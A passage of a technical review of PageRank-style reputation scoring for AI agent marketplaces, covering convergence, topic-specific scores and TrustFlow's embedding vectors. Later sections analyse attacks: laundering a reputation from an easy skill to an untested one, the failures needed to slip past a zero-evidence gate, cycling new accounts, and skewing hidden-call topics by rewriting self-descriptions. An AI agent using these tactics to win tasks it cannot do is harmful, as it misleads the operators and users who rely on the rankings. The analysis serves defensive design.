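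Runs often stop well before the number of rounds that guarantees a given accuracy. The three agents, starting from equal scores at α = 0.85, are within 10⁻⁴ of the answer after 16 rounds because their second eigenvalue is small. A program cannot measure its error directly, so it usually stops when the scores change little between rounds. Gleich shows that the error before a round is at most 1/(1−α) times the change made in that round, or 6.67 times at α = 0.85. A run that stops at a change of 10⁻⁴ may therefore still be off by almost 7 × 10⁻⁴.

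On the two Bitcoin rating networks, Wu and Konstantinidis needed 50 rounds of PageRank to reach a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, compared with the roughly 85 that the formula gives at the usual α. Many applications need only the ranking of the agents, which can settle even sooner. Langville and Meyer report experiments by Haveliwala in which as few as ten rounds gave a good approximation to the final ranking of web pages.

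### Agents that call nobody

An agent that does all its work itself has an empty row in P. If the row is left empty, the network loses some of the total score each round. The calculation still converges, because the contraction proof holds whenever rows sum to one or less, but the scores no longer sum to one. Gleich proves that rescaling them to sum to one gives the same result as the common rule of distributing the agent's score in the same way as the restart.

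The choice of rule can matter a lot. Suppose A calls only B, B calls nobody, α = 0.85, and the walk restarts only at A.

| What happens to B's score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| It goes where the restart goes | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| It spreads evenly over all agents | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| It stays with B, apart from the restart share | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The last rule gives agents a reason never to delegate, or to hide it when they do. If B called A even once, B's score would fall from 0.85 to 0.46, whereas under the first rule it would not fall.

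Brin and Page often removed pages with no outgoing links during the calculation and put them back afterwards. Langville and Meyer object that this is unfair, since an authoritative document may link to nothing and still deserve a high score. The same is true of a specialist agent that many others hire but that hires none itself.

### Updates at different times

So far all agents have updated at the same time. In the distributed version of EigenTrust, some messages arrive late and some peers update more often than others. Without damping, this can reduce the total score. For example, A has 0.7, B has 0.3, and each takes the other's score when it updates. If A updates first, its score becomes 0.3. B then takes A's new score, also 0.3, so the total falls from 1 to 0.6.

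Damping makes late messages harmless in the long run. To see why, give each agent a yardstick uⱼ, the score it would have under an even restart over all n agents. Since u = αPᵀu + (1−α)/n, passing the yardsticks along the arrows and multiplying by α gives agent j only uⱼ − (1−α)/n, which is less than uⱼ. Suppose that every score in circulation, old or new, is wrong by at most a fraction E of its agent's yardstick. When agent j updates, its new error is then at most E(uⱼ − (1−α)/n). As a fraction of uⱼ, it has shrunk by the factor

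1 − (1−α)/(n·uⱼ),

which is below one. Once every agent has updated and the old messages have run out, all errors are smaller, and the argument starts again. The actual restart never enters, because it cancels from the errors, so this covers EigenTrust as well.

The argument assumes that every agent keeps updating and that every message eventually arrives. It guarantees little about speed. For example, in a network of 1,000 agents whose top yardstick is 0.1, the factor at α = 0.85 is 0.9985. Langville and Meyer also describe a method that stops updating web pages once their scores have settled. It saved 17% of the computing time, but its designers did not prove that it converges.

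### How far scores move when the calls change

Call logs change constantly, so a useful ranking should not swing with every new entry. Suppose the matrix changes from P to P′ and the scores from x to x′, with the same restart. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

x − x′ = αPᵀ(x − x′) + α(P − P′)ᵀx′.

Let D be the distance between x and x′ in the sum norm, and let ε be the largest change in any one agent's row, adding up the absolute changes in its outgoing shares. The first term on the right is at most αD. The second is at most αε, because it averages the row changes using the scores x′ as weights. So D ≤ αD + αε, or

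D ≤ ε·α/(1−α).

The multiplier is 5.67 at α = 0.85 and 99 at α = 0.99. If no agent redirects more than 1% of its calls, ε is at most 0.02 (1% taken from some agents and 1% given to others), so at α = 0.85, D is at most 0.113. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove the same bound, but the proof requires the largest change in a row, and their symbol for the size of the change usually means the largest change in a column.

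The bound also shows how many rounds a marketplace saves by starting each run from its previous scores. If rows change by at most 0.001 between runs, the old scores are within 0.0057 of the new ones, and 25 rounds are enough for an error of 10⁻⁴. On the web, the changes were too large for this to help. Langville and Meyer cite a Google spokesperson who said in 2002 that starting from the previous month's scores brought no improvement.

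When only a few agents change their calls, the bound is much tighter. A row can change by at most 2, so D is at most 2α/(1−α) times the combined score of those agents, or 11.3 times at α = 0.85. If an agent with a score of 0.001 redirects all its calls, D is at most 0.0113. High-scoring agents can shift the scores much more. Langville and Meyer therefore distrust a Berkeley test that found PageRank stable after removing a random 30% of pages, because a random sample of the web consists mostly of unimportant pages.

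Stable scores do not guarantee a stable ranking either. In the three-agent example at α = 1/2, suppose C, the lowest-ranked agent, starts calling B instead of A. The scores change from (0.385, 0.359, 0.256) to (0.278, 0.444, 0.278), so B moves into first place and A ties with C. Langville and Meyer mention an example by Lempel and Moran in which one link from a very low-ranking page reverses the whole order.

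Changing α also changes the scores, at a rate of at most 2/(1−α) in the sum norm. In the experiments that Langville and Meyer review, the top of the ranking changed only slightly with α, and lower positions changed more.

### When scores decide who gets called

All these guarantees assume that the calls do not depend on the scores. In a marketplace they do, because a published ranking is meant to influence whom people hire. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose that callers choose partly by rank, and describe the resulting feedback loop. Their convergence proof covers each calculation with a fixed matrix, but not the loop.

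Akian, Gaubert and Ninove (2007) study such a loop in *Multiple equilibria of nonhomogeneous Markov chains and self-validating web rankings*. In the simplest version of their model, a web surfer follows a link to page j with probability proportional to e^(xⱼ/T), where xⱼ is the page's current score. When T is large, the surfer almost ignores the ranking, and when T is small, the surfer nearly always picks the top-ranked linked page. They prove that exactly one ranking is consistent with this behavior if T is at least the number of pages, and that several are for small enough T whenever at least two pages link to themselves.

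One example from Akian and colleagues has three pages. Page 1 links to pages 2 and 3, which each link to page 1 and to themselves, so pages 2 and 3 have equivalent positions in the graph. With T = 1/4, they start every score at 1/3 but give page 2 a tiny advantage. The scores converge to about 0.021, 0.978 and 0.001. If page 3 had started with the advantage instead, the final scores of pages 2 and 3 would be swapped. The example has no damping, but they reach similar conclusions with it.

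The contraction proof extends to such loops if the calls respond weakly enough. Suppose that changing the scores by a distance D changes any agent's row by at most KD. One update then separates two lists of scores by at most αD, as before, plus αKD from the change in the matrix. The total is α(1+K)D, and the update is a contraction if

α(1+K) < 1.

At α = 0.85, K must be below 0.176. (If score also passed through a nonlinear rule on its way along an arrow, the condition would need a further factor.) For the exponential rule above, K is at most 1/(2T), so the guarantee requires T above 2.83. The preference for high-scoring agents is then very mild, since even an agent that held all the score in the network would be at most about 1.42 times as likely to get a call as an agent with none.

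The condition matches a known result for a related model. In *Multilinear PageRank* (2014), Gleich, Lim and Yu let the next step of the walk depend on the current page and on a second page drawn according to the current scores. K = 1 in their model, so the condition becomes α < 1/2, which is the bound they prove guarantees a single solution. They first conjectured that any α < 1 would be enough, then found a counterexample. *Ergodicity coefficients for higher-order stochastic processes* (2019) gives a sharper test that also guarantees convergence, and confirms that α < 1 guarantees neither convergence nor a single solution.

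Failing the condition does not mean that a loop has several answers. Suppose callers follow their own habits, a fixed matrix F, with probability 1−γ, and otherwise pick an agent with probability equal to its score. (The pick can land on the caller itself, which matters little in a large network.) Then K = γ, and at α = 0.85 the condition fails once γ exceeds 0.176. But agent j receives αγxⱼ from the picks by score, and moving that term to the left-hand side gives

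x = α′Fᵀx + (1−α′)v, with α′ = α(1−γ)/(1−αγ).

This is ordinary PageRank with a lower damping factor, so it always has a single solution. With γ = 1/2, α′ is 0.74. Choosing in proportion to score therefore does not harm convergence, whereas a preference that grows much faster than the score can turn a trivial lead into a monopoly. Krishanamachari and Rajesh's rule adds the rank in proportion, but their final score is the product of two separate rankings, so this reduction does not apply to it exactly.

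## Separate scores for separate topics

Every score so far combines all of an agent's work into one number. Suppose that in the three-agent network, the calls from A to B and from B to C were medical questions, and the calls to A from B and C were coding jobs. A delegator using the overall scores would take a medical question to A first, although no agent has ever asked A for medical help. It would try C last, although B consulted C on medical questions.

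An operator can make PageRank scores topic-specific by keeping the transition matrix P and changing the restart distribution v, or by building a separate P for each topic.

### Changing the restart

Haveliwala (2002), in *Topic-Sensitive PageRank*, changed only the restart. He used the Open Directory, a catalogue of web pages that volunteer editors had sorted by subject. For each of its 16 top-level categories, he ran PageRank on the whole web graph with a restart spread evenly over the pages in that category. This is personalised PageRank with a category of pages in place of one home page.

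When a query arrives, the search engine estimates how likely it is to belong to each topic. For each topic, it multiplies the frequencies of the query's words in that topic's pages, then scales the 16 products to sum to one. For "bicycling", the three largest probabilities were 0.52 for sports, 0.13 for regional pages and 0.07 for health. A page's final score is the sum of its topic scores, each multiplied by the topic's probability. Haveliwala included only the three most likely topics in this sum.

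The engine does not have to run PageRank again for each query, because, as in the three-agent example, a mixture of restarts gives the same mixture of scores. To see why, let x₁ and x₂ be the scores for the restarts v₁ and v₂. Adding w times the first PageRank equation to 1−w times the second gives

wx₁ + (1−w)x₂ = αPᵀ(wx₁ + (1−w)x₂) + (1−α)(wv₁ + (1−w)v₂).

The mixed scores satisfy the PageRank equation for the mixed restart, which has only one solution, so a full run would produce the same scores. In the three-agent network, if the medical restart goes to C and the coding restart goes to A, the stored scores for (A, B, C) are (4, 2, 7)/13 for medicine and (8, 4, 1)/13 for coding. For a job that is three-quarters medical and one-quarter coding, the mixed scores are (20, 10, 22)/52.

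Stored scores may no longer mix exactly when some agents call nobody. A longer version of Haveliwala's paper, published in 2003, sends the score of pages without links wherever the restart goes, so the matrix changes with the restart. Suppose A calls only B, B calls nobody, and α = 1/2. Restarting at A gives (2/3, 1/3) and restarting at B gives (0, 1). These average to (1/3, 2/3), but a run that restarts evenly at both gives (2/5, 3/5). The operator can avoid the error by leaving the rows of agents that call nobody empty, storing the resulting scores, and scaling them to sum to one only after mixing.

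Each topic requires one extra PageRank run. A run of 25 rounds on the links from a crawl of 120 million pages took about five hours, so two dual-processor machines could finish all 16 topics in about 20 hours.

The choice of topic greatly changed the results. Even the most similar topic rankings shared only 18% of their top 20 results on average. Haveliwala asked five volunteers to judge the top ten results for each of ten queries. Of the topic-sensitive results, 51% were judged relevant by at least three volunteers, compared with 28% for ordinary PageRank. Most volunteers preferred the topic-sensitive ranking for eight of the ten queries.

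Separate restarts for each topic can also protect small communities. TrustRank restarts only at pages that people have checked, much as EigenTrust restarts at pre-trusted peers. It favours larger communities. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) splits the checked pages by topic, computes a trust score for each topic and combines the scores. This reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with TrustRank.

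A topic-specific restart has a serious flaw for agents, because the score still spreads over every kind of call. With the restart at C, A's medical score is twice B's, even though all of it reached A through coding calls. Seliuchenko makes the same objection to Topic-Sensitive PageRank.

### Changing the matrix

If each topic has its own matrix, a medical score can travel only over medical calls. In the three-agent network, the medical matrix sends all of A's score to B and all of B's to C. C has made no medical calls, so its row is empty, and an even restart fills it with 1/3 for each agent. With α = 1/2, the equations are

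A = C/6 + 1/6
B = A/2 + C/6 + 1/6
C = B/2 + C/6 + 1/6.

In the coding matrix, B and C send everything to A, whose row is empty.

| Matrix and restart | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls, even restart | 15/39 ≈ 0.385 | 14/39 ≈ 0.359 | 10/39 ≈ 0.256 |
| All calls, restart at C | 4/13 ≈ 0.308 | 2/13 ≈ 0.154 | 7/13 ≈ 0.538 |
| Medical calls, even restart | 4/17 ≈ 0.235 | 6/17 ≈ 0.353 | 7/17 ≈ 0.412 |
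| Coding calls, even restart | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

C ranks last overall but first in medicine, and the even restart gives it no advantage. A drops to last in medicine but keeps half of the coding score.

One form of TrustFlow scores agents separately by domain. A classifier assigns each call to one or more domains from a fixed list, and each domain gets its own matrix and PageRank run. The other form replaces the list with numerical representations of text. Seliuchenko tested the domain form on 50 simulated agents in eight domains. It could use only the 70 calls whose text the classifier could read, because the content of the other 612 was hidden. Over ten queries, 74% of the agents ranked in the top five came from the right domain.

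Seliuchenko states that each domain needs about 11 rounds at α = 0.85 for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but the accompanying formula is the one that gave 57 rounds earlier. The test run did stop after eight rounds, but its graph had fewer than two calls per agent, so paths through it soon end.

Separate matrices are older than agents. Richardson and Domingos (2001), in *The Intelligent Surfer*, gave each word of a search query its own matrix and restart. If R(j) measures how relevant page j is to the word, the surfer on page i moves to a linked page j with probability

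R(j) / (sum of R over all pages that i links to),

and restarts on any page with probability proportional to its R. In their tests, R was the fraction of the page's words that matched the query word, so the surfer never visited pages that lacked it.

These weights depend on the text of the page that receives the link. For agents, that would mean weighting a call by the receiver's description of itself, which the receiver can exaggerate. TrustFlow weights a call by what it was about, which at least requires somebody to have made a call on that topic.

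Computing a separate ranking for every word takes far less work than the number of words suggests, because most words appear on few pages. Richardson and Domingos covered 2.3 million words on 1.7 million pages with about 165 times the storage and 124 times the computation of one PageRank run. The storage factor is the average number of distinct words on a page, after removing the 100 most common. In an agent marketplace, storage and computation would likewise depend on how many topics the average agent works in, which is probably a small number.

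Averaging the scores from separate topic matrices does not give exactly the same result as letting one surfer switch between topics. For a job that is half medical and half coding, averaging the stored scores gives about (0.368, 0.301, 0.331). If the surfer instead picks a topic at random before every step, the scores are (25, 21, 20)/66, or about (0.379, 0.318, 0.303), and B overtakes C. Richardson and Domingos show that the two calculations are approximately equal, and they used the average because it can reuse stored scores. The average also suits reputation better, because a surfer who changes topics can carry A's coding score to B over a medical call, which turns a reputation for code into one for medicine.

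In their tests, volunteers rated each of the top ten results from 0 to 2. The total score was 20% higher than for ordinary PageRank on a set of university pages and 34% higher on a larger sample of the web. But some two-word queries did much worse. "Financial aid" scored 8.0 against 12.4 for PageRank, because the phrase has a meaning that the separate words don't.

Nie, Davison and Qi (2006), in *Topical Link Analysis for Web Search*, kept a single walk but gave the surfer a current topic. When the surfer follows a link, it either keeps its topic or picks a new one according to the content of the page. When it restarts, it always picks a new one. A page's medical score is the share of time the surfer spends there with medicine as the topic. Because the topic never affects which page comes next, a page's topic scores add up to its ordinary PageRank. It also means that C's medical score could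 still reach A through a coding call.

They compared the methods on 50 queries over about a million US government web pages, combining each link score with a text-matching score.

| Link score combined with text matching | Share of top ten results that were relevant |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| Intelligent surfer | 12.4% |
| PageRank | 13.4% |
| Topic-Sensitive PageRank | 13.6% |
| PageRank split by each page's content | 13.6% |
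| Nie and colleagues' method | 14.8% |

Nie and colleagues tuned the balance between link and text scores on these same queries, and their method's lead over PageRank and Topic-Sensitive PageRank was not statistically significant. The large advantage in Haveliwala's study almost disappeared here. He ranked pages that contained the query words by link score alone, whereas Nie and colleagues also used text scores, which already largely identify pages on the right topic. Topical reputation may likewise add less in a marketplace that already matches tasks to agents' descriptions, at least when those descriptions are honest.

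*Twitterrank* (Weng, Lim and colleagues, 2010) combines Twitter's follower graph with the topical similarity between users. Weng and colleagues report that it identified influential users better than PageRank, Topic-Sensitive PageRank or the measure Twitter used at the time.

### Thin evidence

Separate matrices divide the same calls into smaller groups, so a single call can change a ranking. If C makes its first medical call, to A, the medical scores change from (4, 6, 7)/17 to a three-way tie. The call changes nothing on the shared matrix, because C already sends all its calls to A. The medical scores change because the scaling, as in EigenTrust, gives an agent's only medical call its entire medical vote.

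When there is too little evidence on one topic, the obvious remedy is to borrow it from related topics. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied when this helps and what it risks. They use only outcomes that a program can check, such as whether a payment went through, and do not propagate peer opinions. A checked result counts the same whoever reports it, so there is no need to judge how reliable the rater is. But Xia and Wang do not have enough results for each agent on each skill.

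Let n(i, l) be the number of tasks that agent i has attempted on skill l, and o(i, l) its average result, from 0 to 1. The estimated trust in agent i on skill k is

[sum over l of W(k, l) n(i, l) o(i, l)] / [sum over l of W(k, l) n(i, l)].

The weight W(k, l) sets how much a task on skill l counts as evidence about skill k. It is 1 when the two skills are the same. Suppose an agent has completed one of two phone tasks and has averaged 0.9 on 20 note-taking tasks.

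| Weight of note tasks | Estimate for phone tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 (each skill separate) | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 0.1 | (1 + 1.8)/(2 + 2) = 0.70 |
| 1 (one score for everything) | (1 + 18)/(2 + 20) ≈ 0.86 |

Xia and Wang call the weight between related skills β. They also tested an adaptive version that multiplies β by the measured correlation between the two skills across agents, and sets the weight to zero if the correlation is negative.

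Each task goes to the agent with the highest estimate for the skill the task requires. Routing regret is the best agent's true ability at a skill minus the chosen agent's, averaged over the skills.

### When separate trust wins

The first tests used 12 simulated agents and four skills in two related pairs, with 500 trials for each setting. A single score per agent was good enough when agents differed little, and separate estimates for each skill were good enough when agents differed a lot and each had plenty of results on every skill. Borrowing across skills worked best when agents differed, results were scarce and the skills were related. With one task per agent and skill, it reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107.

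Borrowing between unrelated skills increased regret by 0.018, but the adaptive version avoided this by reducing the weight. In a separate test, raising β from 0 to 0.1 reduced regret from 0.160 to 0.109, and larger values brought little further improvement, so Xia and Wang used 0.1.

They then looked for real agents in the useful range. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for messages, payments, music and similar tasks, and programs check the results. The public logs cover 14 agents on 168 tasks. The agents combine four ways of organising the work with four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Each task's main app counts as its skill, giving seven skills with an average of 24 tasks each.

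Before any routing, a screening test uses the logs to estimate whether separate trust scores are worth having. It compares the average results of the best single agent, the best agent for each skill and the best agent for each task. On AppWorld these were 0.743, 0.784 and 0.933. A pool of agents passes if choosing by skill gains at least 0.03 over the best single agent, choosing by task gains at least 0.05, and more than one agent wins a skill. The AppWorld pool passed because the gains were 0.041 and 0.190, and the best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments or music.

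The test supports that verdict less strongly than it appears to, because it picks the best agents and scores them on the same logs. Choosing an agent for each skill therefore can never appear worse than choosing one agent for everything, and luck inflates the gain. Suppose all 14 agents were equally good and each independently succeeded on half of its tasks. With 24 tasks per skill, the luckiest agent on each skill would succeed on about 67%, and the luckiest agent overall on about 57%. The test would show a gain of about 0.11 in the share of tasks completed, even though the agents did not differ in skill. The gain in the real data was 0.054. Chance probably added less than 0.11 there, since all the agents attempted the same tasks and some were plainly stronger, but the logs alone do not show how much less.

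Xia and Wang repeated the test on each of AppWorld's three difficulty levels and on a harder set of 380 tasks.

| Pool | Tasks per agent and skill | Correlation between skills | Gain from choosing by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Difficulty 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

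Only the harder set failed. The paper concludes that the gain depends on how closely the skills are related. But the gain is also larger in the pools with fewer tasks per skill, where luck affects the results more, and noisy results lower the measured correlation between skills. Picking the winners on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half would separate skill from luck.

### Laundering a reputation from one skill to another

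Borrowed evidence also gives attackers an opening. Xia and Wang considered an agent with a perfect record on note-taking, which is easy, and no record on phone tasks, which it cannot do. The two skills have a correlation of 0.86 across the honest agents, so borrowing between them looks reasonable. If the attacker has completed B note tasks perfectly, its phone estimate is

(βB × 1)/(βB) = 1.

Both β and B cancel, so the attacker gets a perfect phone estimate after one note task and then receives every phone task. Regret rose from 0 to 0.94, which must be the loss on phone tasks alone. The attacker can take notes, so an average over all seven skills could not exceed 6/7, or 0.86. Xia and Wang list 0.05 as the smallest β at which the attack works, but by their algebra any β above zero is enough.

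The attack can also mislead the operator about whether separate trust scores are worthwhile. Among the honest agents, choosing by skill gained 0.19 on this pair of skills. With the attacker included in the comparison, the gain appeared as −0.06, which would suggest going back to a single score.

Most of the tested defences failed. Limiting the number of note tasks doesn't help when one is enough, and neither does reducing β. Adaptive weights fail because the two skills really are correlated. Splitting the note tasks among up to six accounts worked as well for the attacker as using one. A detector that looked for accounts with perfect note records and no phone record found every attacker, but detection only helps if the operator acts on it.

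The defence that worked was a zero-evidence gate, which blocks borrowing for any agent that has never attempted the target skill. It brought the attacker's regret back to zero without affecting the honest agents' gain of 0.19. An attacker can pass the gate by attempting one phone task and failing it. After m failures, its phone estimate is βB/(βB + m), which beats an honest agent with an estimate of h once

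B > mh/(β(1−h)).

To make up for a single failure at β = 0.1, an attacker needs 57 note tasks against an honest agent at 0.85, but only about 10 against one at 0.5. In Xia and Wang's test, an attacker with one failure needed 64 note tasks. An attacker with two or more failures did not succeed with up to 64, but one failure is enough to pass the gate. The gate therefore raises the number of easy tasks the attack requires from one to dozens, and it best protects skills that have strong honest agents.

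The formula also allows an easier attack. If the attacker's first phone task happens to succeed, its estimate is 1 again, with or without borrowing. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time could keep opening new accounts until one did this, which would take about 20 accounts on average. The usual protection is to start every agent with some imaginary results at an average level. With five imaginary results at 0.5, one success gives an estimate of (1 + 2.5)/(1 + 5) = 0.58, while an honest agent that averages 0.94 over 24 phone tasks still has 0.86. The imaginary results also stop β and B from cancelling, so an attacker with no phone record would need about 130 perfect note tasks to overtake the honest agent.

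Xia and Wang expect peer ratings, and with them propagation, to matter again for the many services that no program can check, such as summarising or translating. The same kind of laundering can then happen through the matrix. Suppose the operator of the three-agent network has too few medical calls and so counts coding calls in the medical matrix at a tenth of their weight. B's row then gives 10/11 to C and 1/11 to A. C has made no medical calls, so its row holds only its coding call to A, and scaling the row to one restores that call to full weight. The medical scores become 0.342 for A, 0.338 for B and 0.320 for C, which puts A first in medicine although it has never received a medical call. The same happens at any weight above zero. If the operator borrows coding calls only for senders that have made medical calls, and fills C's row evenly as before, the scores are 0.249, 0.357 and 0.395,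 and C is back in first place.

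## Reputation as a vector: TrustFlow and its transfer operators

TrustFlow's other form doesn't need a list of topics fixed in advance, as separate scores for each topic do. It gives every agent a reputation vector of 384 numbers and treats a subject as a direction in the same 384-dimensional space. The vector's direction shows what others trust the agent for, and its length shows how much they trust it. Calls about heart disease and calls about blood pressure point in similar directions, so each strengthens an agent's reputation for the other, and nobody has to choose a weight between the two topics.

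### Texts as directions

The directions come from a text embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. TrustFlow uses the family of models that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings*. They trained the models on about a billion pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, so that the vectors of a pair are close together and those of unrelated texts are far apart.

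The usual measure of closeness is the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For vectors of length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Raw embeddings are a poor fit for this purpose because every vector from a given model contains nearly the same component, whatever the text, as Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) found in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*. If that shared vector has length m, two unrelated texts have an average similarity of m². One of the larger E5 models has m = 0.85, so its average is 0.72. Seliuchenko measured similarities of 0.87 to 0.93 between different professional domains, so a rule that passed on reputation in proportion to similarity would pass at least 87% of it over any call. TrustFlow therefore subtracts the mean of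 all embeddings from each vector and rescales the result to length one, which lowers the similarities between domains to between 0.25 and 0.60.

The correction matters little in ordinary search, because the shared component adds about the same amount to every candidate's score and mostly preserves their order. Ren and colleagues gained an average of 0.6 percentage points over 462 tasks by subtracting the mean on that larger E5 model. But TrustFlow uses the similarities as multipliers, and without the correction one way of ranking agents lost 58 points of precision.

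### One round of the update

TrustFlow computes the reputation vector of agent j as

Rⱼ = α[P₁ⱼ f(R₁, e₁ⱼ) + P₂ⱼ f(R₂, e₂ⱼ) + …] + (1−α)Tⱼ + Cⱼ.

Pᵢⱼ is the usual row-scaled weight, and eᵢⱼ is the embedding of the text of the call from i to j. The transfer operator f determines how much of i's reputation passes to j, and which part of it. If f passed every vector on unchanged, each of the 384 coordinates would follow its own PageRank equation and the text of the calls would have no effect.

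The restart prior Tⱼ replaces the single number vⱼ with a vector, the embedding of the agent's own description. If an agent describes itself as a tax adviser, its vector starts out pointing towards tax advice. The last term, Cⱼ, adds outside authority, such as the standing of the agent's website, its record on other platforms or endorsements by a curator, so the reputation of an agent that nobody has called yet can rest on more than its own description.

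### Five operators on one call

Seliuchenko compares five transfer operators. A two-dimensional example shows how they differ. Suppose the sender's reputation is R = (4, 3), with length 5, and the call is e = (0.8, −0.6), with length 1. Their dot product is 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1.4/5 = 0.28, so the call is largely outside the sender's subject.

| Operator | Rule | What it passes on | Length |
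|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | max(0, R·e) × e | (1.12, −0.84) | 1.40 |
| Scalar gating | max(0, cosine) × R | (1.12, 0.84) | 1.40 |
| Squared gating | each Rₖ × eₖ² | (2.56, 1.08) | 2.78 |
| Element-wise cut-off | each max(0, Rₖeₖ) | (3.20, 0) | 3.20 |
| Hybrid | projection if the text is readable, otherwise squared gating | (1.12, −0.84) or (2.56, 1.08) | 1.40 or 2.78 |

TrustFlow records distrust on separate negative edges. A negative coordinate in a reputation vector does not indicate distrust, because the sign of a single embedding coordinate has no meaning on its own.

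Projection and scalar gating always pass on vectors of the same length, here 1.4, and differ only in direction. The receiver gains reputation in the subject of the call under projection, but in the sender's subject under scalar gating. If a medical agent asks a programmer a coding question at this angle, scalar gating passes 28% of the medical agent's reputation to the programmer as reputation for medicine. Seliuchenko criticises this flaw in Topic-Sensitive PageRank, and scalar gating reduces it but does not remove it.

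The other rules work on one coordinate at a time, which causes problems. Squared gating loses the sign of the call, so e = (0.8, −0.6) and the opposite call (−0.8, 0.6) pass on the same vector. The element-wise cut-off can change the direction even when sender and call point the same way. If R = (4, −3) and e = (0.8, −0.6), it passes on (3.2, 1.8), which points 66 degrees away from both.

The result of squared gating also depends on the axes. If the whole space is rotated by 45 degrees, R becomes (0.71, 4.95) and e becomes (0.99, 0.14), while all lengths and angles stay the same. Projection and scalar gating pass on the same vectors as before, rotated by 45 degrees, but squared gating passes on a vector of length 0.70, a quarter of its earlier length. Embedding models are trained to produce the right similarities, and this training doesn't tie any subject to a particular axis, so the dependence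 has little to do with what the texts mean.

### Gates

TrustFlow can put a further gate in front of the operator, a multiplier between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the call strays from the sender's usual subjects. Its main gate uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares differs from another. If a call's shares over the subjects are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the sender's are q₁, q₂ and so on, the divergence is

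D = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Suppose the gate is e^(−λD), the usual way of turning a divergence into a multiplier, and a sender's work is 90% medicine and 10% coding. A call that is 70% medicine has a D of 0.15, so at λ = 1 the gate lets 86% through. A call that is only 10% medicine has a D of 1.76, and the gate lets 17% through. At λ = 5, these figures fall to 46% and almost zero.

### Calls with hidden content

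An arrow without readable text has no embedding e, so TrustFlow substitutes the average of the caller's and the receiver's embeddings. If the two agents work in unrelated fields, the average lies about 45 degrees from each. A hidden call from a doctor's agent to a programmer's agent therefore counts as a call about something halfway between medicine and code, whatever its actual subject. Half of the average comes from the receiver's description of itself, so an agent can influence the topics in which it gains reputation from hidden calls by rewriting its description. Seliuchenko concedes that the method has no defence against calls designed to skew the average.

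Seliuchenko also tried a uniform vector, in which all 384 coordinates equal 1/√384, to represent a call about which nothing is known. Squared gating then preserves the sender's direction exactly, which the paper counts as an advantage, but it shrinks the vector to 1/384 of its length, about 0.26%, because every squared coordinate is 1/384. Projection passes on the uniform vector, which represents no topic. The element-wise cut-off keeps only the sender's positive coordinates, about half of them. This should leave a cosine of about √(1/2), or 0.71, and the measured value was 0.710. With the averaged embedding in place of the uniform vector, the cut-off's cosine fell to 0.017, because two negative coordinates in the same position multiply to a positive one, so the result no longer points in the sender's direction.

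A hidden call has a tenth of the weight of a paid one, so Seliuchenko infers that an attacker needs about ten hidden calls to match one paid call. This holds for calls by the same sender. But if TrustFlow applies the multipliers before it scales each row to sum to one, the scaling cancels the penalty for a sender that makes only hidden calls.

### Ranking by a query

The same embedding model encodes the query, and an agent's score is the dot product of the query with the agent's reputation vector. This equals the vector's length times its cosine with the query, so a search can count the length fully, partly or not at all. For the query (1, 0), an agent with the vector (0.2, 0) scores 0.2 and an agent with (3, 1) scores 3. If only the direction counts, the scores are the cosines, 1 and 0.95, and the first agent ranks higher despite having about a fifteenth of the second's reputation.

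The headline figure of 78% comes from ranking agents by vector direction alone, which ignores how much reputation each has. It is the share of top-five places that went to agents in the right domain in the test described next. The full dot product, and two versions that partly counted vector length, each scored 76%.

### The experiment

Seliuchenko tested the vectors on the same simulated agents, calls and queries as the domain form. Of the 50 agents, five were hubs with many connections, 39 had moderate traffic, four had almost none, and two were a malicious pair. Six of the 50 specialised in two domains. Of the 70 readable calls, 14 included a payment, and the vectors could also use the 612 hidden calls. A denser graph had 156 readable calls. Each query returned five agents. Strict precision counts an agent as correct if its main domain matches the query, and a looser version also accepts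 its secondary domain.

| Operator | 70 readable calls | 70 readable and 612 hidden | 156 readable | 156 readable, looser count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 68% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| Scalar gating | 74% | 62% | 88% | 98% |
| Squared gating | 72% | 72% | 72% | 82% |
| Element-wise cut-off | 68% | 68% | not reported | not reported |
| Hybrid | 68% | 76% | 78% | 86% |

The 98% figure in the abstract comes from scalar gating on the dense graph without hidden calls. Scalar gating came last on the only graph where Seliuchenko reports its results with hidden calls. Yet Seliuchenko included the 612 hidden calls because most real calls between agents will have no readable text.

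Seliuchenko concludes that the amount of interaction data matters more than the choice of operator, and that a mediocre operator on a dense graph beats the best one on a sparse graph. Projection and scalar gating improve by 10 and 14 points with more readable calls, but squared gating doesn't improve, and its 72% on the dense graph is below scalar gating's 74% on the sparse one.

On the 70 readable calls, projection's 68% is below the domain form's 74%, so the advantage claimed for vectors comes from the hidden calls.

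### What the descriptions score alone

Ten queries with five places each make 50 places, so each place is worth two percentage points. Projection leads the hybrid on the mixed graph by one place. Even if the 50 places were independent, a result of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

The paper reports no run against PageRank, Topic-Sensitive PageRank or a ranking by the agents' descriptions alone. The last comparison matters most because it would show whether the graph adds anything. In squared gating, the multipliers are the entries of e², which add up to one and so average 1/384 over 384 coordinates. Almost nothing passes along an edge, so each agent's vector keeps the direction of its description. Seliuchenko measured a cosine of 1.000 between them. If agents are ranked by direction, squared gating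 therefore ranks them by their descriptions, and its score of 72% on every graph is a good guess at the missing result.

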